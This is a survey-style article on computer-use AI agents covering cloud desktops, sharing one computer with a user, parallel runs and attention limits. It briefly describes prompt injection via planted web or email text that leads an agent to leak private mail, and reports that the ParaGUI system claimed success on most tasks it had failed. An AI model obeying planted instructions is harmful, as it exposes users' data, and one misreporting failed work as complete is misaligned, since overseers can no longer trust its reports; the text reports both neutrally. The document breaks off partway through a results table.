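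Asking for a result that works on any computer also helps. Konzelmann asked Mariner to plan party bags for her daughter's fourth birthday. It looked up ideas, chose five items, including temporary tattoos, and gave her a link to each that she could open anywhere.

Documents can diverge in the same way. Suppose a user uploads a budget to the cloud desktop at nine, corrects two figures in the original at ten, and gets the agent's finished version at eleven. That version has the agent's changes but not the corrections, so someone has to merge the two files. The user is unlikely to edit the same file while an agent works in the foreground. Freeing the user's computer makes conflicting edits more likely, and the risk grows the longer the agent takes.

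### Starting and paying for the machine

A cloud desktop also has to start before the agent can use it. In *Computer-Use 2.0*, Bonacci, DuPont and Wendt (2026) describe this "cold start" as the time needed to download a saved copy of the machine and boot it. They say the delay can only be shortened so far, and that shortening it gets harder as the saved copies grow. They work for Cua, which sells this kind of infrastructure.

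Their answer is a warm pool, a small group of machines that have already booted. A new run reserves one and receives its connection details, which takes much less time than starting a machine. When the run ends, the pool restarts the machine in a clean state for the next run. The pool grows when requests are waiting and shrinks only after they have stopped for a while, so a brief lull doesn't cause shutdowns and cold starts. The operator sets a minimum number of spare machines, and a maximum to limit the cost.

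Cua built its pools mainly for training and testing agents, where waiting for a machine to start also leaves an expensive AI processor idle. Start-up time matters less to a person who is working on something else, though it becomes a larger share of the wait as agents get faster. A hypothetical 30-second boot would add less than 2% to a half-hour task, but about a third to the 89.5 seconds that GPT-6 Astra averaged on desktop tasks in tests by Aggarwal and colleagues.

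Someone also has to pay for the cloud machine, as well as the model. A run paused at a login page may occupy a virtual machine until the user responds, and a user with ten runs may leave several waiting. Google offered ten Mariner tasks only "subject to available capacity", and it limits each user's daily Gemini Agent requests and the number of tasks that can run at once. An agent that works on the user's laptop avoids the cost of an extra machine because the user has already bought the computer.

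Developers who don't want to run their own servers can rent the machines. Google joined this market in October 2026 with Agent Compute Engine. The service offers agents isolated "microVMs", according to Fraga (2026) in *Google transforma a infraestrutura do Gemini em um serviço de sandboxes*. These are stripped-down virtual machines that engineers generally use because they start quickly and many fit on one server.

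### What isolation protects

An agent on a cloud desktop can't delete the photos on the user's laptop or read the letter open on its screen, because it has no connection to the laptop. If the agent downloads a harmful program, it ends up on a machine that the provider can wipe. In OpenAI's tutorial, the developer's keys for the paid OpenAI and Daytona services also stay on the developer's computer, and the tutorial's program never copies them to the sandbox.

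None of this protects an account that the agent is signed in to. The takeover keeps the user's password private, but once the user hands back the browser, the agent can use the account without it. An email that the agent sends from a virtual machine still reaches its recipient, and deleting the machine won't recall it.

The agent may also act for an attacker. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page or email, hoping the agent will treat it as an instruction. Google's help page for Gemini Agent warns that such text could lead the agent to copy private information from the user's email and post it on a public website. Keeping the agent off the user's laptop does not prevent this attack, because no file has to leave the laptop.

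Google notes that Gemini Agent may still use Gmail through its remote browser after the user has disconnected Gmail from Gemini. If the browser is still signed in, the agent keeps this access until the user deletes the saved browser data, which Google recommends doing after sensitive sessions. Google also tells users to supervise the agent closely whenever it is signed in to a site with sensitive information, which leaves those who follow the advice little free time.

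Running the work on the provider's computers also raises privacy concerns. Google told Mariner users that it might review their conversations and browsing data to improve its AI. By default, it trained models on the conversations but not on screen captures. A user could also expose a run by accident, since anyone with the link to a shared task could replay its steps, except for the takeovers.

Giving the agent its own account would limit the damage. *Google reveals Gemini Agents* (Hale, 2026) reports that Google's agents for work, announced in October 2026, will each get a Gmail account. If people forward such an agent only the messages it needs, an agent that follows a planted instruction can't reach the rest of their mail through that account. A separate account suits an agent that schedules meetings or answers routine questions. It is less useful for changing a flight the user has already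 booked, because the agent would have to sign in to the user's airline account.

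## How can an agent and its user share one computer?

An ordinary desktop has one pointer, one front window and one keyboard focus, which determines which program receives typed text. Suppose a user is typing an email when an agent on the same laptop clicks a search box in the browser. The pointer moves, the browser moves in front of the email, and the rest of the user's sentence goes into the search box. If the user then clicks back into the email, the agent may type its search terms there.

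According to Bonacci and colleagues, developers mostly avoided this conflict for about two years by giving the agent a virtual machine. Developers have also tried to let the agent work on the user's own machine, where the files and logins are, by giving it a second desktop on the same PC, by letting it operate single windows in the background and, on phones, by giving it a virtual screen.

*OpenGCUA* lists five things an agent must handle on a real computer: sharing control with the user, windows that move while it works out its next step, users who change their instructions partway through, target windows hidden behind others, and an accumulation of old tabs, similarly named files and expired logins.

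### A second desktop on the same PC

*UFO²* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft research system for Windows, gives the agent its own desktop on the user's PC. It uses remote-desktop software, which normally shows the screen of another computer, to connect the PC to itself. Windows then opens the agent's desktop as a second session and shows it in a "picture-in-picture" window that the user can move, resize or minimise. Windows keeps a separate queue of clicks and keystrokes for each session, so the agent can bring programs to the front of its own desktop while the user types undisturbed on the main one. From a small panel on the main desktop, the user can give the agent tasks, answer its questions or cancel a run without opening the second desktop.

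Programs in the second session run under the user's account, with the same credentials, settings and network connection, so the user should have to do much less uploading and signing in than with a cloud desktop.

Zhang and colleagues present the second desktop partly as a way to make their agent's slowness less inconvenient for the user. The agent took one to two minutes on complex tasks, longer than a skilled person would take. They say the design adds minimal overhead, but they did not measure its memory or processor use. Their experiments measured how often the agent completed Windows tasks, and its best results on two benchmarks were 30.5% and 32.7%, which are low by today's standards. They did not test the design with users, so the results don't show whether someone could work comfortably alongside the agent.

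Microsoft later put a similar design into a product. Its *Copilot on Windows* (2025) announced that volunteer testers could try Copilot Actions, an agent that works in an "agent workspace". According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the workspace is also a second Windows session, but the agent has its own account. With the user's consent, it can read and change files in six of the user's folders, including Documents, Desktop and Pictures. It can also use any program installed for everyone on the PC. A browser running under another account normally has none of the user's cookies, so this agent probably has to sign in to websites again, as it would in the cloud.

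Microsoft says the workspace is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations, but gives no figures. In the preview, the PC would not go to sleep while Copilot had an active conversation, and a user who tried to shut it down could see a warning that someone else was still using it.

### Clicks that leave the window where it is

The other approach for desktops is to keep a single session and have the agent operate a window without bringing it to the front. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) introduced this in April for the Mac version of Codex, the company's app for programmers. Codex has its own cursor, and several agents can work at once "without interfering with your own work in other apps". A day later, MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* described a test in which Codex looked for news in Slack and two other apps while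 the reviewer dealt with email. The reviewer found Codex slower than a skilled person who knew the programs, but still useful for background jobs.

Simulating a click in a background window is hard. Bonacci (2026), in *Inside macOS window internals*, describes three attempts on the Mac. The simplest method adds the click to the same stream of events as the physical mouse's, so macOS moves the pointer too. Sending the click to one program leaves the pointer alone, but Chrome discards clicks that lack certain details a real mouse supplies. Bringing the window forward first works but interrupts the user.

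His company's answer is Cua Driver, an open-source program released six days after OpenAI's announcement. It gives an agent three methods to try in order:

1. The agent looks for the button in the window's accessibility tree, a structured list of buttons, text fields and other controls that exists mainly for screen readers. If the button is there, the driver asks the program to press it. This needs no pointer, and other windows can cover the button.
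2. If the tree doesn't list the button, the agent picks a point in a screenshot of the window. On a Mac, the driver uses an undocumented part of the operating system to make the program behave as though its window were in front, and sends the click to that program alone. With Chrome, it first sends a decoy click to a point outside every window, because Chrome blocks some actions unless the user has clicked recently.
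3. If both fail, the driver raises the window for a few milliseconds, clicks, and returns the focus to the program that had it.

The driver also reports whether each action had an effect, so the agent knows whether to try the next method. According to Cua's documentation, the driver can confirm only accessibility actions by itself, because for those it can read the control's new state from the accessibility tree. Even then, some programs display a change that they haven't applied. The agent therefore often has to check the window again before continuing. Each extra check can mean another turn of the agent loop, so an agent may take longer in the background than in the foreground.

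Relying on undocumented parts of macOS is also fragile, since Apple could change them in any update. Bonacci and colleagues run more than 500 automatic checks to catch when this breaks the driver. In checks of background operation, the driver passes if its action changes the target program without moving the real pointer, shifting the focus or reordering the windows. It also passes if it correctly reports that it cannot perform the action in the background.

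Whether a user can keep working while an agent runs depends partly on the operating system. Codex became able to operate Windows programs on 29 May 2026, according to *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026), but jxnl.co's *three ways codex can use a computer* (2026) notes that it takes over the active desktop there. In June 2026, a Mac user could therefore keep working while Codex ran, but a Windows user had to wait. Cua Driver works in the background on both systems. On some Linux desktops, it does not send background keystrokes because it cannot determine which window would receive them.

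### Asking before taking the screen

Even if an agent raises a window for only a few milliseconds, a fast typist's keystroke could go to the wrong program. *OpenGCUA*, which uses Cua Driver on the Mac, tries the same methods in the same order but tells the agent to coordinate with the user before bringing a window to the foreground.

Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) reported in September that Claude could now do something similar, working in the background on Macs. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude first looks for a direct connection to the service, then tries a browser, and operates desktop programs only if neither works. It uses background windows by default and generally waits if the user is typing. It asks permission the first time in each session that a task needs the full screen.

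This might work well for someone writing a report, who can finish the paragraph when a request appears, approve it and go make coffee. But Claude asks only once per session, so a user who agrees in the morning may lose the screen again in the afternoon without being asked. Typing is also an imperfect sign that someone is busy, because a person who has stopped typing to reread a contract clause would not want the screen to change either.

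But if the user has gone out, the run has to wait for them to answer the request. Anthropic offers a "Full control" setting that lets Claude take over the screen while it works. This makes sense when the user is at lunch, since sharing the computer then has no benefit.

### Looking at the right window

An agent can disturb the user just by taking a screenshot. In one of *OpenGCUA*'s tests, Qwen3.8-Max was shopping on Amazon in a background window and took a screenshot of the whole desktop. It showed a login page for Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, because that window was in front. The model then brought Amazon to the front and took another screenshot, which would have interrupted anyone typing a password on the Taobao page. GPT-6 Astra, running on the same software, captured the Amazon page directly without rearranging the windows.

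The agent's view of the screen can also go out of date, because the agent often acts several seconds after seeing it. Little changes in that time on a machine reserved for the agent, but on a shared one the user may close a tab or move a window. *OpenGCUA* ties each action to a particular window or tab, so that a click does not land in another program when the user switches to it. It cannot guarantee that the button hasn't moved within the window.

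OpenGCUA also tested several models on four jobs on a real Mac, such as filling in a visa form and comparing hotels. GPT-6 Astra completed all four, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-Max three each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash two. With one run per job, this is weak evidence about which model is best. The results cover cost and completion but not how often the agent got in the user's way, which is the main question about sharing a computer.

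### A second screen inside the phone

Phones usually tie an app's activity to the physical screen, which makes it hard for an agent to work while the user is using the phone. *AOHP*, a modified version of Android released in June 2026, can run an app on a virtual display while the user has another app open on the physical screen. The phone treats the virtual display as a screen but does not show it.

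On 30 tasks with real apps, the same agent averaged 54.44% completion on ordinary Android and 75.56% on AOHP. On the tasks it fully completed on both systems, it was 44.21% faster on AOHP. These gains can't all come from virtual displays, because AOHP also gave the agent text descriptions of screens and ways to act without tapping. The developers did not test the displays separately.

Google had already announced a version for ordinary phones in February. According to *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), users would be able to ask Gemini to book a ride or reorder a meal and keep using the phone. The feature began with the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 in the United States and Korea. Tom's Guide's *Gemini just got a 'floating bubble' multitasking upgrade that's a game changer* later listed two Samsung folding phones as well.

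Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes how Gemini books a ride. The user asks for a ride to the airport and may have to confirm a plan. Gemini then opens the ride app in a virtual phone environment on the device, where the user can watch it, take control or stop it. The user usually confirms the ride at the end. 9to5Google's *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* adds that Gemini cannot reach the rest of the phone, and that Google processes the virtual screen in the cloud. The user therefore has to trust Google's servers with what the app shows, even though the app runs on the phone.

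The Android Developers Blog (2026) says that Gemini can use information already in the apps without extra work from the apps' developers. Gemini puts groceries in the user's own cart, which avoids the problem of two separate carts. Google warns that Gemini can leave the groceries there if the user never completes the order. A user who forgets about them could then pay for them in a later order.

### When both edit the same file

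A second session, a background window or a virtual screen keeps the agent's clicks separate from the user's, but the agent and the user can still change the same files. If they both edit a budget, the agent's save can erase corrections the user made while it worked. Some programs prevent this by locking an open file, and Google Docs merges edits as people make them. If a cloud agent edits its own copy instead, someone has to merge the two versions afterwards.

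Working in the same window is even harder, because if the user scrolls while the agent is choosing where to click, the agent may click the wrong cell. OpenAI promised only that Codex would not interfere with the user's work in *other* apps, and OpenAI's *Computer Use* advises people who want to keep using their browser to give Codex a different one. It also warns that changes Codex makes through a desktop program may not appear in Codex's review pane until the program has saved them to disk, so a user could check the budget and approve it without seeing the latest edits.

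The simplest protection is to have the agent work on a copy. One of *OpenGCUA*'s tests required the agent to fill in 125 answers in a workbook and save a completed copy without altering the original. The user can then compare the two, though anyone who has edited the original in the meantime still has to merge the two versions.

### When a program ignores background clicks

The 3D modelling program Blender, the game-making tool Unity and most desktop games accept clicks only from the main stream of mouse events, so background clicks on them do nothing. According to an earlier version of Cua's documentation, the driver would then briefly bring the program forward, making the pointer visibly jump, and return the focus within a frame or two. A user might tolerate this once, but the hundreds of clicks in a modelling job would make the mouse unusable. Cua now advises retrying such actions in the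 foreground "while nobody is using the machine", so the agent and user have to take turns when the agent needs to click in these programs.

A background click can also do the wrong thing, which may be harder to notice than a click that does nothing. On a Mac, Chrome turns a background right-click at a point on a web page into a left-click. An agent trying to copy a link's address from the right-click menu could open the link instead, and on some pages the left-click would trigger an unintended action. The agent can avoid this problem by using an accessibility action if the link is in the page's accessibility tree.

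Blender should work better in a second session, where it is in the foreground on the agent's desktop and receives the agent's clicks through that session's normal input. An app on a phone's virtual display has the same advantage. Google has also limited Gemini to selected apps, which lets it avoid those that cause trouble.

### When two agents need one app

Cua Driver lets several agents work on the same computer if each has its own windows. They still share one screen, keyboard and focus, and the driver sends their ordinary clicks and keystrokes one at a time. This queue should add little delay, because agents spend most of their time waiting for the model.

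But taking turns click by click isn't enough if the app has only one window. Suppose one agent is entering a dentist's appointment in a calendar when another switches the view to next month. The first agent's next click may land on the wrong date even if it is delivered correctly. The second agent has to wait until the first has finished the whole entry, or use a separate window.

In *UFO²*, a coordinating agent divides each request into parts and assigns every application its own specialised agent, so all the Excel work within one request goes through the Excel agent. Microsoft's workspace instead gives each agent a separate desktop, so two agents could each open a copy of the calendar if the program allows it. Neither design has a rule for what happens when two requests, from the same user or different users, need the same 10 o'clock slot.

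### Mistakes in the user's own environment

An agent that works on the user's machine avoids uploads and many logins, but it can also delete the user's own folders by mistake. Anthropic states that there is no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. Claude asks permission before using each app, but an action in one app can affect another. For example, if Claude clicks a link in the email program, the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome.

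OpenAI prevents Codex from operating terminal programs or the Codex app, since either could let it get around its security rules. Codex also cannot approve administrator requests. It can still submit a form on a website where the user is signed in, and OpenAI warns that the site may treat this as the user's own action.

The second desktop in *UFO²* offers less protection than it appears to. It keeps the agent's error messages off the main desktop, but the agent still has the user's identity and can reach the same disk. Microsoft's separate account is safer because it keeps the agent out of folders the user hasn't shared. It is also meant to let Windows distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. But the agent can change files in the shared folders, so a user who gives it access to Pictures to rename photos is also trusting it not to delete them.

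Privacy can limit what the user does while an agent works. Anthropic warns that Claude's screenshots may include anything visible on the screen, and recommends closing sensitive files and programs before Claude starts. Someone following this advice could write a report while Claude works, but would avoid online banking.

The computer also has to stay on. Claude needs it awake with the Claude app open, so closing the laptop usually stops the run. OpenAI offers an optional "locked use" mode that lets Codex keep operating programs after the Mac locks, which helps users who direct it from another device.

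## How much time does running several tasks at once save?

When an agent has its own screen, the user can start another run before the first finishes, as Operator and Project Mariner allowed. The time saved depends on what the runs are for and how often the user has to step in.

### Three uses of parallel runs

The simplest use of parallel execution is to run unrelated tasks at the same time, such as ordering an enamel mug and booking a campsite in OpenAI's example. If the order takes 20 minutes and the booking takes 30, both are done after 30 minutes instead of 50.

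An agent can also split one task into parts. To find the cheapest offer for a phone, it can send a worker to each of five shops and then compare what they report.

Several workers can also attempt the same task, with the system keeping the best result. OpenAI tried this with ChatGPT agent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. The agent made up to eight attempts at each question at once and kept the answer with the highest confidence rating. This raised its score from 41.6 to 44.4 but took up to eight times the work. The method improves accuracy but not speed, because the agent can't pick the best answer until the slowest attempt has finished.

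An agent's confidence may be a less reliable sign of success on the web. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) tested agents on questions that required several facts from different pages of a site, and found that trained agents often finished more confidently without fully solving the task.

### How far splitting can help

Some steps have to happen in order. An agent can't compare five shops before it has visited them, or pay before it has chosen. Let *d* be the share of a task's time that must run in order, and *n* the number of workers. If the rest divides evenly among the workers, the task can become faster by a factor of at most

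1 / (*d* + (1 − *d*)/*n*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. ChatGPT agent's lamp search in 2025 took 50 minutes. Suppose 20 minutes of that work had to be done in order, so that *d* is 0.4, and five workers shared the other 30. Each would need 6 minutes, and the search would take 26 minutes, about 1.9 times as fast. Ten workers would cut it to 23 minutes, and no number of workers could get it below 20.

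Coordination reduces the gain further. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term for it and gives the example of a code review in which 80% of the work can be divided and coordination wastes a fifth of the agents' capacity. Two agents are then 1.43 times as fast as one, four are 2.22 times as fast, and eight are 3.08 times as fast. If coordination wastes enough capacity, several agents are slower than one.

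The parts of a task also rarely take equal time. *EffGen* (2026), which describes a system for agents built on small language models, calculates speed-up by dividing the total time of all the parts by the sum of the slowest part's time and the overhead. If one lamp shop has a confusing website and takes 14 of the 30 minutes, the search takes at least 14 minutes, however quickly the other workers finish. On real tasks with uneven parts, the system was 1.4 to 2.8 times as fast, though these were not GUI tasks.

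### Measured speed-ups

The measured gains for GUI agents are mostly smaller than that. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) tested a manager model, Claude Opus 4.6, that divides tasks among several agents. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, median time fell from 26.6 to 21.4 minutes and the success rate rose from 43.8% to 48.5%. The gain was larger on Odysseys, a set of much longer tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of shorter web tasks whose steps mostly have to run in order, the system was slower than a single agent, partly because the manager's planning took time.

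*Agent JIT Compilation for Latency-Optimizing Web Agent Planning and Scheduling* (Winston, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that splitting tasks was slower on average. The researchers used imitations of DoorDash, Gmail and Amazon to compare three methods: one worker does the whole task, up to four workers share it, or several workers each attempt all of it and the first to finish wins. They chose the 27 tasks so that each method was best for a third of them. Sharing suited requests such as getting the first three reviews from each vendor, but not looking up the prices of two items on one page, because dividing the work took longer than doing it.

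Sharing the task among workers was slower but more accurate. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate rose from 70.4% to 88.9%, probably because each worker had a simpler job. Running several attempts at the whole task in parallel cut the average time from 129.6 to 98.4 seconds but barely changed the success rate. Parallel attempts can therefore save time if the system keeps the first result instead of the best, since a single worker may get stuck on an awkward button but all of them are less likely to.

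Winston and colleagues also built a scheduler that picks a method for each task. With GPT-4.1, it took 9% less time than a single worker, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 15% less. The 10.4-fold speed-up that their paper emphasises comes instead from turning a task into program code, so that the agent doesn't need to call a model at every step.

*Beyond Sequential Interaction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of splitting a task. Its system, ParaGUI, has a planner (GPT-5.4) that hands parts of a task to up to five workers (Seed-1.8, a cheaper model from ByteDance). Each worker has its own Linux desktop, and all share a folder. The workers report back in text, and the planner decides what to do next once they have all finished. The test had 233 tasks, including web searches, online shopping and office files.

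ParaGUI completed 46.4% of the tasks, against 33.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 working alone, and needed about half as many steps. When several workers run at the same time, the step count includes only the steps of the worker that takes the most. But Claude is a different model, and it takes many more steps than Seed-1.8, which averaged 36.7 working alone, slightly fewer than ParaGUI's 38.7. Seed-1.8 completed only 27.9% of the tasks, though, and often stopped early with a wrong answer.

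It is fairer to compare ParaGUI with Seed-1.8 working alone on tasks that both got right. On shopping tasks, ParaGUI cut the steps from 43.1 to 31.7 because each worker could take a different shop. On web searches, it needed more steps than Seed-1.8 alone (31.1 against 25.6) and over four times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

To isolate the effect of parallel work, Yu and colleagues also ran the same planner with one, three and five workers on 51 of the tasks. The average number of steps fell from 60.5 with one worker to 39.0 with three and 33.3 with five, while the success rate stayed at about 40%. Using five workers instead of one therefore cut the steps by a factor of 1.8. This corresponds to a *d* of about 0.44 in the formula for splitting, close to the 0.4 assumed for the lamps.

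| Test | One worker | Several workers sharing the task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, OSWorld | 26.6 minutes | 21.4 minutes | 1.24 |
| *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, Odysseys | 162 minutes | 110 minutes | 1.47 |
| Winston and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | 157.3 seconds | 166.2 seconds | 0.95 |
| Winston and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 129.6 seconds | 148.5 seconds | 0.87 |
| Yu and colleagues, one worker against five | 60.5 steps | 33.3 steps | 1.82 |

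The last row is probably too favourable, because it counts steps instead of time and leaves out the planner's own calls.

Agents that work through the command line have gained more. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra was on average 1.54 times as fast with two agents as with one, and 2.05 times as fast with four. For Claude Opus 5.5, the averages were 2.02 and 2.49. These agents share unfinished work directly, so none of them has to wait for a planner to collect the results. The GUI tests in the table used older models. Newer models may divide work better, but they also finish sooner when working alone, which leaves less time to save.

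### How many agents can one person manage?

Unrelated tasks have no shared steps, so in principle ten machines can finish ten equal tasks in the time one task takes. Actual savings come close to this when no task needs a person. *WebCoach* (2025) tested a web agent on a large batch of tasks in up to five browsers at once, starting the longest tasks first. The test took under 14 hours, which the paper describes as an 83% reduction. Five browsers can save at most 80%, so its estimate of the time needed to run the tasks one at a time was probably a little high.

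Most errands do need a person, to sign in, choose between options or approve a payment. Researchers who studied people controlling several robots faced the same problem 20 years earlier, and they called the number of robots that one person can keep usefully busy the **fan-out**. (Some engineers, as in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), use the word for a coordinator handing out parts of a task.) Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula

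fan-out = time a robot can be left alone / time it needs from the user + 1

The ratio is the number of other robots the user can attend to while one works alone, and the 1 adds that robot itself.

Suppose an agent works alone for 9 minutes, then needs the user for 3, and does this three times to finish an errand. The fan-out is 9/3 + 1, or 4. Ten such errands take 360 minutes one after another. Each needs 9 minutes of the user's attention, or 90 minutes for all ten, and no agent needs the user for the first 9 minutes. The ten errands therefore take at least 99 minutes, however many machines are available. Running four at a time takes 111 minutes, so adding six more machines would save only 12 minutes.

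Attended time is 90 minutes in every case. A user who runs the errands one after another also has 270 minutes free between requests. A user who runs four at once finishes the list much sooner but has almost no free time until then, because attending to the other errands fills the time that background execution freed.

A faster agent makes parallel runs less useful. If the agent works alone for 3 minutes at a time instead of 9, the fan-out drops to 2. The ten errands then take 180 minutes one after another, but they still need 90 minutes of the user's attention.

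Olsen and Wood (2004) found the same pattern in *Fan-out*, using simulated robots that searched a maze. Their formula differs slightly in counting only the robots that are working, and would give 3 for the errands. With the simplest robots, people kept an average of 2.54 working at the slowest speed but only 0.89 at the highest, when a robot hit an obstacle before its user could get back to it. The slow robots were no more productive as a group, since their number multiplied by their speed was 7.6, compared with 8.0 for the fast ones. A high fan-out can therefore just mean that the agents are slow.

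Making the robots more capable was a useful way to raise the fan-out, the number of robots one person could keep going at once. With robots of the same speed, people kept an average of 1.46 going when the robots stopped at every obstacle, and 5.11 when the robots could plan a way around nearby ones. The average for the planning robots rose to 9.09 in mazes with fewer obstacles. Similarly, a GUI agent that can deal with a pop-up or a sold-out date by itself should let its user run more tasks at once.

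### Uneven requests, switching and hidden errors

The errand example assumes that requests arrive one at a time, just as the user becomes free, but in practice several may arrive at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that have both stopped to wait for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While the person answers one question, the other agent does nothing.

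Agents can avoid some of this waiting by asking before they are stuck. In a mathematical model by Wang and colleagues, each agent can look for the answer in old records, ask the user, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. An agent with other work left can do better by asking early, since the user may reply while it is busy. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. Making these choices for all the agents together cut the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three simpler rules, in 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each. The model assumes that the user's answers are always right. Asking early keeps the agents busy, but to reduce the 90 minutes of attention in the errand example, they have to find more of the answers themselves.

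The example also leaves out the time it takes to switch between errands. If the user needs an extra minute each time to remember what an errand was about, each request takes 4 minutes instead of 3. The fan-out falls to 3.25, and the ten errands take 120 minutes of attention.

Supervising each agent probably takes more effort as the number of agents grows. Olsen and Wood calculated that one type of robot demanded about 39% more effort per robot when people kept 4.4 robots going than when they kept 1.6 going. They attribute the increase to monitoring all the robots and switching between them. In another test, a smaller screen that forced people to scroll raised the effort by 25% to 46%, so the layout of a list of runs could matter too.

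Crandall and colleagues tested whether such estimates predict what people achieve. They had 13 volunteers alternate between steering a robot and doing other tasks, to measure how long the robot could be left alone and how much attention it needed. From this they predicted how quickly a person with three robots would find nine targets in a maze, and 24 other volunteers then tried it. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex ones, people whose robots needed instructions at every junction finished much sooner than predicted. They had spread the robots out and ignored any that had no target nearby, which worked because any robot could collect any target. A user who has agents booking a dentist's appointment and a campsite can't ignore one in the same way, because both bookings have to be made.

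The most doubtful assumption is that an agent in trouble will stop and ask for help. Many of the simulated robots stopped at obstacles, where their users could see them, but GUI agents often carry on and report success. Yu and colleagues examined 125 tasks that ParaGUI had failed and found that it had reported 111 of them as complete. In about half of those, a single worker had made an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a value or clicking in the wrong place, and the planner had no sign that anything was wrong. If the user spends 5 minutes checking each of the ten errands, the errands take 140 minutes of attention instead of 90. A user who skips the checks saves that time but may discover the errors much later.

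Programmers, who have the most practice with parallel agents, usually run about as many as the example suggests. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users at Microsoft, eight of whom typically ran three coding sessions at once. One sometimes ran 20 in the cloud, but only for small, separate problems. Another said that with five or six sessions he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Even these users failed to notice agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and forgot which session was doing what.

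Long and colleagues built a tool that plans the work and shows which agents need attention. In a test, 16 programmers using it completed 63% more small jobs in a given time and supervised an average of one more agent at their busiest moment. However, they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents. The test covered only short coding tasks, so the gain for errands on the web could be quite different.

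### Usage caps and price

Providers' usage caps, as well as the user's attention, limit how many tasks can run at once. When ChatGPT agent came out in July 2025, OpenAI allowed most paying users 40 messages a month and Pro users 400. Someone with 40 messages who used eight agents per errand, at one message each, would run out after five errands. In late 2026, Dots limited each user to one agent.

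The number of tokens that parallel workers use depends on whether they divide the task or repeat it. In Yu and colleagues' test with different numbers of workers, five used only 16% more tokens than one, since each did part of the task. Most of the extra tokens came from adding a planner. Even with one worker, ParaGUI used about twice as many tokens as Seed-1.8 alone. Four workers that each attempt the whole task can use up to four times as many tokens as one. That could be reasonable when a few minutes matter, but not when the user isn't waiting for the result.

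For some work, a single agent may offer most of the benefit of several. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) found that parallel agents produced slightly better programs than one agent, at several times the cost. Prompting a single agent to check its own work achieved part of that improvement for much less.

### Websites, shared accounts and the last ticket

Websites may restrict users who run many agents at once. Shops and airlines often limit how many requests a visitor can make, and ten agents searching one airline for the same user may set off its bot detection. Each CAPTCHA that results takes more of the user's attention. Spreading the agents over ten airlines should cause fewer of these problems. Winston and colleagues ran their tests on imitation sites and acknowledge that rate limits and bot detectors can disrupt their method, so it may take longer on real websites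 than it did in their tests.

Runs can also interfere with each other. One task that suited racing was to forward the first two emails in an inbox and delete the originals. In a real inbox, once the fastest worker has deleted them, the next worker will find two different emails at the top and may forward and delete those too. Another task that suited racing was "buy any taco". On a real site, the slower workers would have to stop before paying, or they could place several orders.

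Workers on separate desktops can still interfere with each other if they change the same thing. In Yu and colleagues' study, ParaGUI and Claude alone each completed only one in ten of the tasks that required searching for information and writing it into a file, and ParaGUI took more steps. ParaGUI's workers had to edit different parts of one document and sometimes overwrote each other's edits.

Searching in parallel and buying once is safer than buying in parallel. *AOHP* applies this rule to shopping on phones. The system can search many shops at the same time without asking, but the user must explicitly confirm each purchase. Confirming takes some of the user's attention, which limits how many errands one person can run, but it prevents duplicate orders. The same approach works for a sold-out concert. Five agents can watch five ticket sites for a returned seat, but if two find one at the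 same moment, the user has to approve one purchase and stop the other.

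## Do people get more done while an agent works in the background?

While an agent works in the background, its user is free to do other work, but they may spend much of that time checking on the agent or trying to remember where they left off. In a 2026 experiment, people who did sums while an agent filled in a spreadsheet got more done than when they did both jobs by hand. In another experiment that year, people who waited a minute or two for an agent felt they made more progress if they could plan their next steps with a second assistant, but they also found this more mentally demanding.

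### Sums and a spreadsheet

In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people to imagine they were teaching assistants who had an arithmetic assignment due and also had to copy students' grades from a reference table into an old grading system. The main job was the arithmetic, which consisted of two-digit additions and subtractions. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, could enter the grades on a virtual machine in a window behind the arithmetic. The grades made up three columns of 16, and the researchers instructed the agent to fill each column and then put two mistakes in it.

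A correct sum earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. A correct grade earned 3 points, because entering grades took people about three times as long, and a wrong grade lost 12. Blanks scored nothing. The researchers chose 12 because, in trial runs, people ignored the agent's mistakes when the penalty was smaller and avoided using the agent when it was larger. A full column that nobody checked was worth 18 of a possible 48 points. Correcting one wrong grade gained 15 points, as much as 15 correct sums.

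Each person worked through eight sessions of eight minutes. They did both jobs by hand in the first and last. In the six sessions between, they had the agent's help and used each of three ways of following it twice:

- **Chat only.** The agent's text messages appeared in a chat window behind the sums, much as they do in many products.
- **Text display.** A small window that always stayed on top also gave a short summary of what the agent was doing. Its colour never changed.
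- **Sidekick.** The small window also had a thumbnail of the agent's screen, and it turned from green to yellow, orange and then red as failed steps piled up. When the user came back to the agent, Sidekick replayed what it had done with a spoken summary, and the agent waited until the replay ended.

| | Total score | Spreadsheet score | Wrong grades | Task switches | Seconds with the agent per switch |
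|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 115 | | | | |
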